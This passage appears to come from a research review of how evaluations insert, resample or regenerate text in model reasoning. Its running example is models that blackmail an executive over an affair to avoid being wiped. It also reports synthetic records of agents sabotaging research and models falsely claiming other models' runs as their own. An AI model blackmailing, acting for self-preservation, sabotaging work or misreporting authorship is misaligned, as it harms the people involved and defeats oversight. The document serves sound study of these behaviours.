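The direction of the change may explain the rest. In one run, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and the model moved from thinking about Kyle's passcode to thinking about how to use his affair. In another, the model itself wrote "However, that's speculative" and then planned to email the board about the business risks of the wipe. Both count as changed plans, but the first moved the model closer to exposing the affair and the second moved it further away.

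A language model has no separate record of who wrote the text in front of it. If two insertions produce exactly the same input, the model's continuations have the same probabilities, whether a person typed the sentence or the model generated it. The methods can therefore differ only in which sentences they insert and where. Let $c$ be the reasoning so far, $x$ an inserted sentence, and $q(x)$ how often a method inserts that sentence. The average effect is

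$$\sum_x q(x)\,\bigl[\,p(\text{blackmail} \mid c, x) - p(\text{blackmail} \mid c)\,\bigr]$$

Only $q$ depends on the method, just as only the mixture of states was wrong at the robot's junction.

Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of continuations. A vague doubt, such as "But I'm not sure", lowers this to 58%, while a specific one, such as "Kyle could simply report the threat", lowers it to 20%. If researchers always insert the vague sentence, they will find an effect of 2 percentage points. If 70% of the model's own doubts are specific, resampling will find an effect of about 29 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of adding a stock phrase, while the second measures the effect of the model doubting its plan in its own words.

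Selecting resampled sentences for their content can also put the model in a state it rarely reaches. If the model expresses doubt at that point in only 2% of continuations, an effect of 29 points would change the overall blackmail rate by about 0.6 points. Doubt would then explain little of the model's ordinary behaviour, despite its large effect when it occurred.

Macar and colleagues also had an agent compose sentences using the model's own word probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so making a sentence likely is not enough. But a likely sentence can be vague, so the resampled sentences may have worked better because they fit the context or because they said something specific. A better test would be to have someone else paraphrase each resampled sentence while keeping its specific point. If the paraphrases worked as well as the originals, the content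 would explain the difference.

On mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences worked better than resampled ones. Only 9% of them had no local effect, compared with 32% of resampled sentences, and they changed the plan more often. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. For example, a prompt to check the last step makes sense in almost any calculation.

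### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

Deleting a sentence may have no effect because the model expresses the same idea two sentences later. *Resilience* measures how persistent an idea is:

1. Remove the sentence and have the model write the rest of its reasoning again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If it is similar enough, remove it too and resample from there.
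4. Repeat until nothing similar appears. The number of rounds the idea survived is its resilience.

The researchers then compared the outcomes of runs from which an idea had disappeared completely with those of runs that contained the original sentence. Their measure of importance was

$$\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

where $a$ ranges over outcomes such as acceptance, a professional appeal and explicit blackmail. The result is 0 if removing the idea changes nothing.

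They applied this to 20 blackmail runs from each of four models, with 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Inserting such statements, whether foreign or resampled, also had almost no effect. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail mattered more.

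The result for plans partly follows from how the measure is defined. If no sentence in a run resembles "threaten to expose the affair", the run is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused it to go differently. The result for survival statements is more informative, because a model can easily blackmail someone without first writing that it wants to survive.

Even so, the threat of being wiped may still have had an influence, because the emails still described the wipe after the researchers had removed every sentence about survival. To test the threat itself, they would have to change the emails. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation.

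### When a model treats the text as foreign

Inserted text can also fail to change a decision because the model rejects it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell inserted text from their own. They wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text that favoured the other answer at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued, they asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own.

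Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning or its reply and 9% of the invented earlier replies. It never flagged text it had written. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. With the most effective method, it caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Many of those insertions were easy to spot because of how they were made. The researchers could not edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so they placed the text in its visible reply, after a tag that marked it as thinking. Claude rarely writes such a tag when answering a casual question. When it explained why it had flagged these cases, it mentioned the odd structure 97% of the time. A model's stated reasons can be wrong, but the tag plausibly gave the insertions away, and it would not appear in the model's normal reasoning.

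Models also returned to their usual answer without flagging anything. Claude Opus 4.5 did this for 25% of the insertions in its reasoning and 28% of the invented replies. Across models, the ability to flag insertions was almost uncorrelated with the tendency to resist them (0.08). Writing style mainly affected flagging, while resistance depended mostly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

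This makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher inserts an argument for blockbusters and the model still chooses indie games. Such arguments may have no influence on the model, or it may have discounted this one because it was unlike what the model would normally write. Discounting of this kind could also explain some of the weak effects of foreign sentences in the blackmail study.

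### A high detection rate without a control

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic records of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and presented the agent's turns as the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 said 88% of them were not its own. The researchers had no records of comparable misconduct by the model itself, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own actions. The model may have recognised that it had not written the turns, or it may tend to deny bad behaviour, or both.

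A smaller experiment gives some evidence against simple denial. When the researchers inserted objectionable answers to questions about ethics and AI safety, Claude Opus 4.5 usually rejected the content but rarely said that someone else had written it. However, these answers were short opinions, which are very different from a long record of sabotage.

Results on coding runs show why the missing control matters. Each model judged which runs were its own, from a set that included other models' runs. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of them, including most of its own successful runs. If the test had included only other models' runs, Claude would have seemed almost perfect at detecting them.

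Other models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. A difference in success rates between a model's own runs and those of other models can therefore look like self-recognition.

The testing software introduced another clue by adding hidden tags to the messages when it reloaded saved runs by GPT-5.2. The log viewer did not show these tags, but Claude Opus 4.5 could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence. Removing them shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by about 8 points in the opposite direction on coding runs. The only way to find such a fault is to inspect the exact text that the software sends to the model.

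To compare models fairly, Wang and colleagues also gave 14 of them the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, and some older models scored below chance. The original turns came from public datasets rather than from the models under test, so the experiment measured how well a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, which does not require it to recognise its own writing.

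When the researchers asked the models only to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned tampering. The lack of a mention doesn't prove that the insertion was harmless, since models often resist inserted text without commenting on it. The newest models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so anyone studying a later model should measure its rates separately.

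### How models process their own text

A prefill can change a model's behaviour even if the model neither flags nor resists it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about their next token. They used *entropy*, which is 0 when the model is sure of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability over more options:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

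Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and the other models' answers was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest for those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference.

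Surprise seems to be part of the cause. Llama has an internal signal that tracks how unexpected the latest token was, and artificially raising this signal made the model less certain about what to write next. A sentence the model did not write could therefore alter its decision just by being unexpected. Suppose a model chooses blackmail in 90% of runs, and an irrelevant remark about the weather lowers this to 80%. If a sentence of doubt also lowers it to 80%, the doubt itself may have contributed nothing.

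A model's own words can also be off-policy if they come from another context. In one experiment, researchers asked Llama to describe haggis and saved the opening of its answer, "Haggis is". They then asked it to think of any food and made its answer begin with the same words. Its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain than when it had been asked about haggis, and the same happened with all seven other topics. The model without chat training showed the opposite pattern. This supports the researchers' view that the chat model had already settled on a different topic, rather than the alternative explanation that an open question always leads to more varied text.

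Llama could also report that an answer had an opening it did not write (a prefill), but it seems to use a different mechanism for this. After it finished an answer, the researchers replaced its stored internal data about the question with data from a question that matched the opening. In four of five topics, the probability that it reported a prefill then fell below 1%. The part of the change related to entropy and surprise had no effect on the report. Asking a model whether it wrote some text is therefore a poor way to find out whether the text affected its behaviour.

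These experiments used older open models and simple prompts. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose context constantly mixes their own text with tool results and documents.

### Regenerating the transcript

To avoid explaining a model through text it did not write, researchers can have the model under study write every assistant turn. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) did this in *Tokengeist* for a method that traces a statement back through a conversation. The method uses a model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes, to find the turns behind a statement, then repeats the search from each of those turns. In one example, an airline agent promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The promise depends on the customer's illness and on a booking record that the agent looked up much earlier.

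GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the original airline and retail conversations, but the method used the attention of smaller open models. Their attention shows how they process the finished conversation, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced it. Tang and colleagues therefore rebuilt many of the conversations, keeping the users' messages and the tool results but having an open model write every assistant turn again.

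As in mock replay, the recorded tool results fit only the recorded calls. The researchers therefore let the model try each call up to eight times and kept the first attempt that matched the recorded one. For ordinary replies, they generated four versions and kept the one closest to the original. If no attempt was acceptable, they restored the recorded turn and excluded any statement that depended on it.

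The main result held up, with the repeated search again scoring higher than the single search. On its own versions of one set of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.0 with the repeated search and 52.5 with the single search, compared with 72.1 and 39.5 on the original conversations. The score combines the share of proposed links between turns that were correct with the share of correct links that the method found. The repeated search also scored higher with the other model and on the airline conversations.

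The models reproduced only 44% to 51% of the tool calls, and long chains of dependence were more likely to contain a failure. The remaining statements therefore had shorter chains, which are easier to trace, so the higher scores on regenerated text do not show that the method works better there. Choosing replies that resemble the record adds the same kind of bias as counting only finished replays. Regenerating a transcript makes its text on-policy without making it a fair sample of the model's conversations.

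A finished transcript also has to keep its original instructions when it is processed again. When the researchers included the complete prompt, the model's attention matched its attention during writing in all 36 turns they checked. Without the system prompt, the three most important sources matched in none of the turns in one set and 8% in the other. Even with the complete prompt, attention shows where the model drew information from, but it doesn't show which source would have changed its answer. The reference answers came mainly from other language models, so the scores measure agreement with those models' annotations.

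### When a foreign prefix is acceptable

A foreign prefix is the right input if the deployed model will also have to continue text it did not write. Some products switch from one model to another halfway through a task, and some developers write the opening of every reply. Replies from an earlier version of the same chatbot may also do little harm, since old prefixes caused less of the error in OpenAI's forecasts than the test environment did.

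Text the model did not write is also enough to show that the model can do something, such as continue an inserted plan to delete a database, but not how often it would do so in normal use.

Sometimes the foreign text is what researchers want to study. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning under the same question without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. This shows that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning even when the hint itself is absent. But the selected reasoning all reached that answer, and might have favoured it without any hint. Copying reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint would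 show how much of the effect came from the hint.

For claims about why a model normally acts as it does, resampled text is the better choice. Researchers who use foreign text anyway should report these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Continue from the same point many times without inserting anything | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Insert an irrelevant foreign sentence of similar length | An effect of surprise instead of meaning |
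| Remove the model's own sentence and put it back with the same software | An effect of formatting |
| Ask about authorship for both the model's own runs and foreign ones, with similar success rates | A habit of claiming successes or disowning everything |
| Count how often the model writes a similar sentence at that point by itself | A strong influence that almost never operates |

Researchers should report how often the model returned to its original course separately from how often it flagged the text. If an irrelevant sentence changes the decision as much as a sentence of doubt does, they have not shown that doubt matters. If the model's own sentence has a different effect after they put it back, they should fix the software before interpreting any other result.
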